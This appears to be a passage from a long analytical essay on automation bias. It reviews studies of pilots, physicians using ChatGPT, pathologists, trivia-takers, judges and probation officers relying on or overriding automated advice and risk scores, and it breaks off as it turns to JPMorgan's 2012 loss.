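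*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added a comparison group with no automation, which earlier work on automation bias lacked. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

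The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events without an alert (omission errors), while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

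They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently rate a system below its true reliability and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves, so a warning that the system is fallible may change what they believe about it without changing their habits. The aided students also didn't seem to put the attention they saved to other use, since they found the session just as difficult as the unaided students did and were no better at the joystick task.

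Cleared cases resemble the events in which the aid gave no alert, so the omission figures are more relevant to false reassurance. But they probably exaggerate the effect of a risk score that fails to flag danger. Students could see the truth at once by looking at the gauges, which is why the unaided group missed so few events. An officer interviewing a frightened woman has nothing comparable to check, and would miss many dangerous cases with or without a score.

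Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

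The summary of the 1999 paper reports that unaided participants outperformed those with a highly reliable aid. That is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Skitka's report to NASA also gives the totals:

| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
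| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is the total minus the other figures. The unaided students seem to have received full marks on those events by default, since they had no wrong instruction to follow. Even with that advantage, they did worse overall than the aided students. The aid caused many errors but was still worth having, at least if every event mattered equally.

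### Doctors with faulty advice from ChatGPT

The students in Skitka's experiment had little training and nothing at stake. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians who had just completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences and took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The investigators randomly divided 44 physicians into two equal groups and gave each physician 75 minutes to work through six written cases.

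Alongside the usual reference works, all participants could consult recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. One group saw the six recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the investigators had deliberately inserted errors into three of them. The cases came in random order, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025).

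The score covered much more than the final answer. A physician named up to three possible diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible one, plus up to two points for the findings that supported or contradicted it. The leading diagnosis was worth up to two points, as was each of up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

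These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they appear to cover all six cases, and the second group had sound advice on three of them. If its members did as well as the other group on those three, they averaged about 62% on the three with faulty advice, a fall of about 23 points. NEJM Clinician, a journal that summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

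All 44 physicians in the trial had taken 20 hours of training, and the AI's wrong advice still had a large effect on them, even though using the AI was optional. The result is sometimes taken as proof that training doesn't protect doctors, but the trial can't show that without an untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. Qazi, Ali and others in Lahore have since tested whether warning signals reduce the effect.

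Experience seems to help more, but it doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to grade how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

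### Would a wrong colleague have done the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected to the usual reading of the Lahore trial as evidence of automation bias. They argue that any wrong information would mislead a doctor, whether it came from a machine or a person. If they are right, the trial measured how much misinformation harms diagnosis rather than automation bias.

The design gives no answer to this, since both groups had the same chatbot and differed only in whether its advice contained errors. To settle the matter, the investigators would need a group that received the same faulty text in the belief that a human colleague had written it. They would also need a group that received the sound text under the same human label, because people may use advice from a colleague differently even when it is right. The part of the effect that is due to automation would then be

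(score with sound AI advice − score with faulty AI advice) − (score with sound human advice − score with faulty human advice)

If this came out near zero, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

Existing studies give only indirect evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards another person's advice, and about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's, but the two figures come from different experiments with different tasks. A junior doctor may well find a confident senior consultant harder to contradict than a chatbot.

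The objection also applies better to commission errors than to omission errors. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events the aid didn't flag. The aid had given them no wrong information about those events, so misinformation can't explain the misses. The students didn't look because they expected an alert. A human lookout who fell asleep might cause the same failure, so a human comparison would be worth running there too.

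The dispute matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, although a wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally whoever suggested it. If doctors trust advice more because it comes from a machine, a hospital could try to change how it presents the advice or how doctors regard it. If they are vulnerable to plausible errors from any source, making the advice more accurate would probably do more good.

The Lahore trial also had no group working without advice, so it doesn't establish that faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI recommendations helped participants greatly, but wrong ones made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

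### Giving up "I don't know"

A false sense of security requires people to feel surer while having less reason to be. The flight simulations and the Lahore trial measured errors but not how sure people felt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured both, along with people's willingness to give no answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The details were chosen because people rarely write about them online, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer by leaving a blank or writing "I don't know". Some could consult the model. In the last experiment, its answer appeared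 automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants a small financial stake. They earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
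|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b (repeat of 1a) | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes, AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes, AI shown automatically | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

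The effect is large in every row. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence after every question on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and without stakes, their confidence averaged 29.6, and they were right 28% of the time. The ratings weren't explicitly probabilities, but the two numbers are so close that people seem to have had a fair idea of how little they knew. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9, and they were right 10% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 points to about 66.

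Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring false security directly. A caseworker who says "I don't know" about a case is likely to ask a colleague or go back to the file. If having the system's answer available stops her from admitting that she doesn't know, she is also less likely to make those checks.

Financial stakes helped a little. People consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), declined to answer slightly more often and gave more correct answers. But following the AI still left them worse off. Under the payment terms, answering made sense only if one had a better than even chance of being right. The average participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

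The results could still reflect sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't because the tool was usually wrong. The participants didn't know it was wrong, and Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard judges reliance by how good the advice could be expected to be. A person who doesn't know what colour a cartoon turtle is, and who has often had good answers from chatbots, isn't foolish to accept the chatbot's answer. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others. The experiments show that people became more confident when given an answer, even a worthless one, but not that they would be equally credulous about a tool they knew to be unreliable.

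The same consideration weakens the comparison with human advice. Capraro told IBM Think, the company's online magazine, that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether", but a participant with no first opinion could not have integrated a second. No participant received advice from a person either, and as in Lahore, a group with a confidently wrong human adviser would have helped. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think reported on it, and answering film trivia is very different from making a decision about someone's safety. Still, the effect appeared in all five experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

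Asking about confidence may have changed behaviour. In experiment 2, 17% of unaided people declined to answer, about half the share in the other experiments, possibly because being asked how confident they were made people feel they were expected to answer. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, so the contrast between 29.6 and 75.9 comes from one experiment of 812 people.

### Pathologists against the clock

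Errors that researchers plant may differ from those a working system makes. *Stuck on Suggestions* used a real image-recognition model and the mistakes it actually made. Twenty-eight specialists, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's estimates on screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

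These estimates matter because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly estimates that a sample meets this threshold, the test may miss a mutation and leave the doctors falsely reassured.

The researchers therefore counted how often a specialist moved to the wrong side of the 25% line, which decides what happens to the patient, after seeing a wrong estimate from the model. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. In 29 others, a specialist moved from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct estimate. So the AI's influence at this line was slightly harmful on balance, even though it reduced the average error in the specialists' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

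Both results may overstate the effect of the AI's advice. All the specialists worked unaided first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, although the two-week gap should have limited this. No group repeated the task without AI, and people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some of the 38 reversals would presumably have happened anyway.

The 7% in the pathology study can't be compared directly with the 65% in Skitka's experiment, because the two figures have different denominators. Skitka divided by the number of wrong instructions, while the pathology researchers divided by all judgements, including those on which the AI was right. As a share of all events, the omission and commission errors of Skitka's students together come to about 6%. Comparing systems by their "rate of automation bias" therefore requires checking what the rate is a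 share of.

The specialists made 19 of these harmful reversals under the time pressure of a countdown and 19 without it. Their errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value instead of 19.4. With so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present it only as a description.

A measure that uses nearly all the judgements gives firmer evidence. For each image, they calculated

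reliance = |final − own estimate| / (|final − own estimate| + |final − AI estimate|)

which is 0 if the specialist ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its number. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but modest increase. People in a hurry did lean more on the machine, though apparently not enough to push more of them over the line in this small sample. A ten-second timer is also a poor imitation of a real laboratory, where the pressure comes from a pile of cases that lasts all day.

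More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. Confidence rose here too, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, but estimates also improved on average, so some of the increase was justified. The specialists who felt most confident while using the AI also relied on it most, so their confidence is a poor guide to when their work needs checking.

### How often the system is wrong at work

Experimenters choose how often the system errs, or choose material that it gets wrong. The system was wrong on half of the cases in Lahore, 30% of the later mammograms and almost all the film questions. A deployed system may be wrong much less often. Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to analyse, so their results can be used to study how people respond to an error, but not to estimate how many errors a hospital or police force will face.

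The laboratory figures could also be too high or too low for real practice, so one can't simply multiply the effect by the error rate at work. Physicians who notice one absurd recommendation in six cases may examine the rest more carefully, whereas a doctor who sees one bad recommendation a month has little to alert her. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to fear the steady system more. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient has more at stake and can ask a colleague.

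Errors that a model makes on its own are also harder to catch than many of those planted in experiments. Experimenters often plant a mistake in a case that a competent person could solve alone, whereas a working model tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous cases that an unaided person would often have got wrong too. Following the model in such cases does less additional harm, but a human reviewer is also less likely to notice the error.

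Whether a system does more good than harm depends on its error rate *e*:

net effect per case = (1 − *e*) × gain from correct advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

In Skitka's experiment, correct prompts increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event, and the aid's failures reduced them by about 0.52. The aid failed on 12% of events. If the students had kept treating it the same way, it would have stopped being useful at a failure rate of roughly 20%. That threshold is lower if wrong advice does more harm than correct advice prevents. The gain and loss can't be calculated for the Lahore trial because all its physicians received advice.

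To measure a system's net effect, researchers have to leave its errors as they are and compare people who have it with people who don't. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) did this with 50 American physicians, half of whom had a language model in addition to conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. Working alone, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. On those cases, physicians who had the model would probably have scored better if they had followed it more often, which is the opposite of the fault that the Lahore trial produced.

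## Judges and risk scores in American courts

American judges have used risk scores for more than twenty years, and they often overrule the scores. In one large city, bail judges depart from the recommendation in 18% of cases. In Virginia, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison on the basis of their score received one. These decisions by working judges are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people defer to a system's recommendations. The figures don't show whether the judges were right to depart from the scores, but the most detailed study of bail decisions suggests that most of the judges were not.

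### What the judge is told

A pretrial score estimates how likely a defendant is, if released, to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again, usually within a few years. Most are points schemes like VioGén's, based on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an earlier review that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores in this range are informative, but inaccurate enough that a judge could improve on them.

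*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) describes how judges receive risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city. Soon after an arrest, a pretrial services officer interviews the defendant, checks criminal records and enters the information into a risk assessment tool. The tool adds up points on two scales, one for the risk of missed court dates and one for the risk of new arrests, and converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. It recommends release without conditions in about 25% of cases, release with regular check-ins in about 59% and detention in about 16%. The judge receives a report with the two scores, the recommendation, the charges and the risk factors, but doesn't have to follow the recommendation. The tool never recommends money bail, yet judges set it in about 47% of cases.

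In Virginia the score is even less prominent. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a set of worksheets after the conviction. The cover page shows the sentence range recommended by the state's guidelines and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the official ticks if the offender's score is low enough. The score itself is on a later page, and it is only a ranking, not an estimate of how likely a new offence is. Judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but for a low-risk offender both the ordinary sentence and the alternative count as within them, so a judge can ignore the tick without explanation.

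### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994 and needed prison beds for them, so it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Its sentencing commission designed a risk score to select them. The commission analysed the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years, then set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter fell below it. The score went into use statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud.

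Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation influenced sentences by comparing offenders just below the cut-off with offenders just above it, who were otherwise almost the same. Those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges did pay attention to the score, but less as time went on, whereas complacency would have made them rely on it more. Stevenson and Doleac infer that the judges didn't find the tool useful.

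They then compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool arrived. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because heavier sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, which it should have done if the tool had helped judges lock up the more dangerous people.

One reason may be that new offences are hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Another is that judges were pursuing a different goal. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. With the tool in use, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders.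 It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree entirely with the prediction, so the decision is not necessarily an error or a sign of distrust in the algorithm. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges strictly following the recommendations and found that fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reoffending would also have risen slightly. Whether the judges' departures from the recommendations made things better or worse therefore depends partly on how much one values leniency towards the young.

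Prosecutors and defence lawyers also shaped the decisions attributed to judges here. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, many of them after bargaining between the two sides, both of whom could see the risk score. Some of the reluctance to follow the score may have come from prosecutors.

### Bail judges who overrule the score

Bail is easier to study because the law in the mid-Atlantic city gives judges a narrow aim. They should release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests, and they may not consider blame or punishment.

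Even so, a simple count of failures would be unfair. A lenient judge releases more people and will usually see more of them arrested, however well she reads each case. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead:

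effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores

A positive result means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the score alone would have.

The second rate is difficult to estimate because some low-scoring defendants were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done outside. The court assigns its roughly 60 judges to cases more or less by chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release far more than others. The researchers measured how misconduct changes from the stricter judges to the more lenient ones, then extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone below a given score.

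On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The 90% figure also appears in the published version of the paper.

These figures depend on the extrapolation. If anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants might have misbehaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Still, the finding held up under other extrapolations and other definitions of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness, and found that these judges did worse than the algorithm on both.

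Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations overall. They overrode more than half of its recommendations to detain, but about 12% of its recommendations to release. The rate for release recommendations is more relevant to false reassurance than the overall rate.

That alone doesn't mean they relied on the tool too much, since most of those defendants would have caused no trouble. But a 12% override rate is poor protection if the overrides are no better than random. A judge who overrides the tool in a random 12% of the cases it cleared will look independent in the statistics, but she will catch only about 12% of the dangerous defendants it missed and release the other 88%.

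### A randomised trial and the review's verdict

Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions, testing the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score based on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, though in many of those cases they must have been going to make the same decision anyway. Judges with and without the score did not differ significantly in how often they released people who went on to offend, or in how often they were harsh with people who would not have offended.

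Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, with a sample of 1,891 and outcomes that occurred in close to 30% of cases. But if the two groups were equal in size, a true difference of 4 percentage points in such an outcome would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed one the size of the 2.4-point harm that Angelova and colleagues attribute to judges' discretion.

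An analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, also described in the review, found that the Public Safety Assessment on its own made more mistakes than judges working without it. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. This looks like the reverse of the finding in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies examined different tools and seem to have made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a strict cut-off could not make the algorithm look worse. If the Public Safety Assessment's cut-off was too strict, judges could improve on its recommendations by being more lenient, even if they were no better at telling who was dangerous.

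Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges, and that this should ease fears of automation bias in the courts. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in American courts, and that there is little research on how judges' behaviour changes over the years.

Their conclusion seems right about how judges behave on average. Judges often override the score, its effects on their decisions are modest, and in Virginia its influence shrank. But averages can hide over-reliance in particular cases. A judge might ignore ten sound warnings and then accept the one low score that was badly wrong. Experiments with planted errors can isolate cases in which a low score conflicts with signs of danger. None of the court studies does this, so they don't show how judges respond in such cases.

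Some evidence also suggests that recommendations can strongly influence undecided judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a reassuring recommendation, one that favored leniency, increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright also found that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

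### Probation officers who raise the rating

Probation officers, who supervise convicted people in the community, also overrule risk scores. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision. Officers had scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the total placed the person in one of four levels, with those at higher levels supervised more closely. Officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval, and they did so for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it.

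Among the 27,480 people whose level changed, Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted levels matched rearrests over the next two years:

| Level | Rearrested, by original level | Rearrested, by adjusted level | People, original level | People, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
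| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The original risk levels separated people well by likelihood of rearrest, apart from the 33 people at the top level, who are too few to matter. After the overrides, people at the high level were no more likely to be rearrested than people at the moderate level. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

Much of this damage came from a policy that let officers raise the risk level of people convicted of sex offences, whatever their score. Officers put 93% of those they moved up at the highest level. For this group, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is close to chance. When officers used their own discretion in other cases, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

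The officers' written reasons help explain why their judgement didn't improve the predictions. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides cited factors the tool had already counted, such as drug problems or a criminal record. An officer who raises a rating because of a drug problem counts it twice, much as the judge near Seville counted Stefany González Escarraman's answers twice. Some other reasons, such as electronic monitoring, were about how much work a person would need and had little to do with risk.

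The people whom officers moved to a higher risk level received closer supervision, which may also explain the fall in accuracy. If that supervision prevented crimes, a correct override would look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both sets of levels cover the same people, so the overall rate had to be the same whether or not supervision worked.

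*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on parole in Georgia, gives some reason to take the objection seriously. The researchers examined 8,352 people whose scores were close to a threshold between supervision levels. Officers overrode the algorithm's recommendation for 26% of them. When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer people were rearrested within three years. When they chose lighter supervision, there was no significant effect. The researchers used chance variation in which officer each parolee was assigned to separate the effect of the override from differences between parolees.

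So a low rearrest rate among people whom officers moved up counts against the override in the federal study and for it in Georgia. Both findings can be true, because closer supervision may reduce crime for almost anyone who receives it. Harsher overrides would then work even if officers chose people at random. The Georgia results are evidence that supervision works. Assamidanov and Powell also suggest that the officers noticed things the algorithm had missed, but their design can't show this without a comparison with extra supervision given at random.

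Earlier studies of overrides, most of them Canadian, found much the same as the federal one. In those that Cohen and colleagues summarise, overrides generally made predictions less accurate, and none found an improvement, although the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant in an Ohio study of 11,008 young people. In most of these studies, changing a person's rating can also change the outcome, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that probation officers' overrides improve prediction.

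Cohen and colleagues still don't recommend banning overrides. If officers couldn't change a rating openly, they might change the answers that produce it, or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than the rating requires.

### When overrides help

A person with only the algorithm's information can still improve on a crude points scheme by weighing the facts better, but having information that the score lacks is a more promising advantage. At a bail hearing, a defence lawyer might explain that the defendant has strong ties to the neighbourhood, which the form does not record. The judge also sees the defendant's clothes and manner, which may be no guide to risk.

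Angelova and colleagues tested whether the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were making good use of information outside the recorded facts. They built a second algorithm that predicted the release decisions of those judges, and of the rest, from the recorded facts alone. Because it followed each group's usual pattern consistently, judges would do no better than its predictions if their other information were useless. The judges who had beaten the first algorithm clearly did better. The rest did worse than the predictions of their own decisions, so whatever else they were responding to seems to have added noise.

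The researchers also collected details from case files that the original tool did not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the stronger judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. Both groups overrode the score about equally often and for seemingly similar defendants, so a court administrator could not have used override rates to identify which judges to trust. Years of experience would not have helped either. The one notable difference in background was that the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

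This is the best evidence that discretion can add something, but it is limited because ten per cent of about 60 judges is only about six people. In any group of 60 judges, a few will look good partly through luck. The comparison with the copies makes luck a less likely explanation, though the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

People may also be able to spot a wrong score. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers were more likely to override recommendations that the system had miscalculated. Noticing that a score doesn't fit the case is probably easier than improving on a correct one, and it may be the most useful thing a human reviewer does.

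Feedback could help people learn which of their hunches to trust. In a well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but they were told after each prediction whether it was right. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) notes that people did worse than the algorithm without this feedback. Judges do not get feedback after every decision. They may hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but they can never learn whether someone they jailed would have behaved well. It is only a reasonable guess that regular reports on outcomes would improve judges' decisions to override risk scores, because the experiment did not involve judges or overrides.

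Partial feedback can make decisions worse. After a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores. The stronger judges largely ignored such events. A judge would need to see the outcomes of all her releases to learn from them, including the hundreds in which nothing happened.

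### Why Spanish police may behave differently

Spanish officers, who accept 95% of VioGén's ratings, seem to defer to risk scores far more than American judges do, but part of the difference comes from the rules on what each group may change. The difference is largest for decisions to treat a high-rated case more leniently. American bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, whereas Spanish officers under the 2019 protocol could not lower a rating at all. The gap is smaller for decisions to treat a low-rated case more cautiously. Bail judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, while Spanish officers apparently raised 5% of ratings. American federal probation officers used their discretion to raise about 8% of low ratings, or about 16% including increases under the policy on sex offences and similar rules.

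Judges' goals help explain why they override risk scores, at least at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from young offenders' scores in a pattern that fits their traditional leniency towards youth. A police officer assessing a victim has no similar reason to set aside a high score. Goals cannot be the whole explanation, though, because bail judges have only one lawful goal and also override the score.

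Fear of blame is another plausible explanation. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may make release safer for the judge, because she can point to it if the person reoffends. This might explain an odd result in Virginia, where a separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac offer this "political shield" as a hypothesis. Albright's results are consistent with it, since they suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* sets out a formal model in which departing from a recommendation itself carries a penalty, but this shows only that the idea is coherent.

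A judge may follow a risk score to protect herself from blame, even if it doesn't reassure her. She may think a defendant is dangerous but release him anyway because she can use the score to defend her decision. The same could be true of a police officer who accepts a low rating. In that case, retraining either of them to be more sceptical would do little good. No study in either country has distinguished people who believe the score from people who use it to avoid blame.

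Who bears the burden of caution may matter as well. Jailing a low-risk defendant mostly burdens the defendant and the jail, not the judge, while a Spanish officer who raises a rating creates patrols and reassessments for her own colleagues. That would discourage Spanish officers from raising ratings, but this is conjecture, and it doesn't fit well with what federal probation officers did. They moved thousands of people to higher levels even though closer supervision meant more work for their own service.

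The effect of workload is just as uncertain. Heavy caseloads may make Spanish officers rely on the score more, but bail judges are also busy, in a court that sits around the clock. No researcher has compared the two groups under similar caseloads. Having lawyers at the hearing may help judges more than having time, because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each have a reason to point out what the score leaves out, whereas Lobna Hemid had only the officer filling in the form to do this.

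## A bank's risk model and the 2012 JPMorgan loss

In January 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase began using a new statistical model to measure the risk in its Chief Investment Office. The new model showed about half as much risk as the old one, and the office kept enlarging a position that went on to lose about $6 billion. The model was not AI in today's sense, and it ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets. But the bank and the US Senate both investigated the loss and published long reports that drew on internal emails and interviews. The reports show how people in the organisation relied on a risk number, and how some of them may have used it for their own ends. No such record exists of what Spanish police officers or American judges were thinking when they accepted a low score.

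### Value at risk

Banks often sum up the risk of a portfolio in a figure called value at risk, or VaR. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million, its losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in twenty:

P(loss in one day > VaR) = 5%

Analysts typically estimate the figure by applying each daily price change from the past year or so to today's positions and finding the loss that only the worst 5% of days exceed.

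The figure does not measure how large the losses will be on those worst days. Two portfolios could both have a VaR of $10 million even if one loses $11 million on each of those days and the other loses $500 million. Or suppose a position earns $100,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $50 million on the other day. It loses about $400,000 a day on average, but its 95% VaR is zero because it makes money on more than 95% of days. Selling insurance against company defaults has roughly this pattern, with small regular premiums and an occasional very large payout.

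A one-day risk figure is also unsuitable when a bank can't sell its position in a day. If the position is so large that selling it would push the price down, past price changes are a poor guide to what selling would cost.

Banks use VaR as a control by setting a limit on it. Traders who exceed the limit have to reduce their positions or ask for permission to keep them. A VaR below the limit, like a low-risk rating from VioGén, gives nobody a reason to look further.

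### From a breached limit to a $6 billion loss

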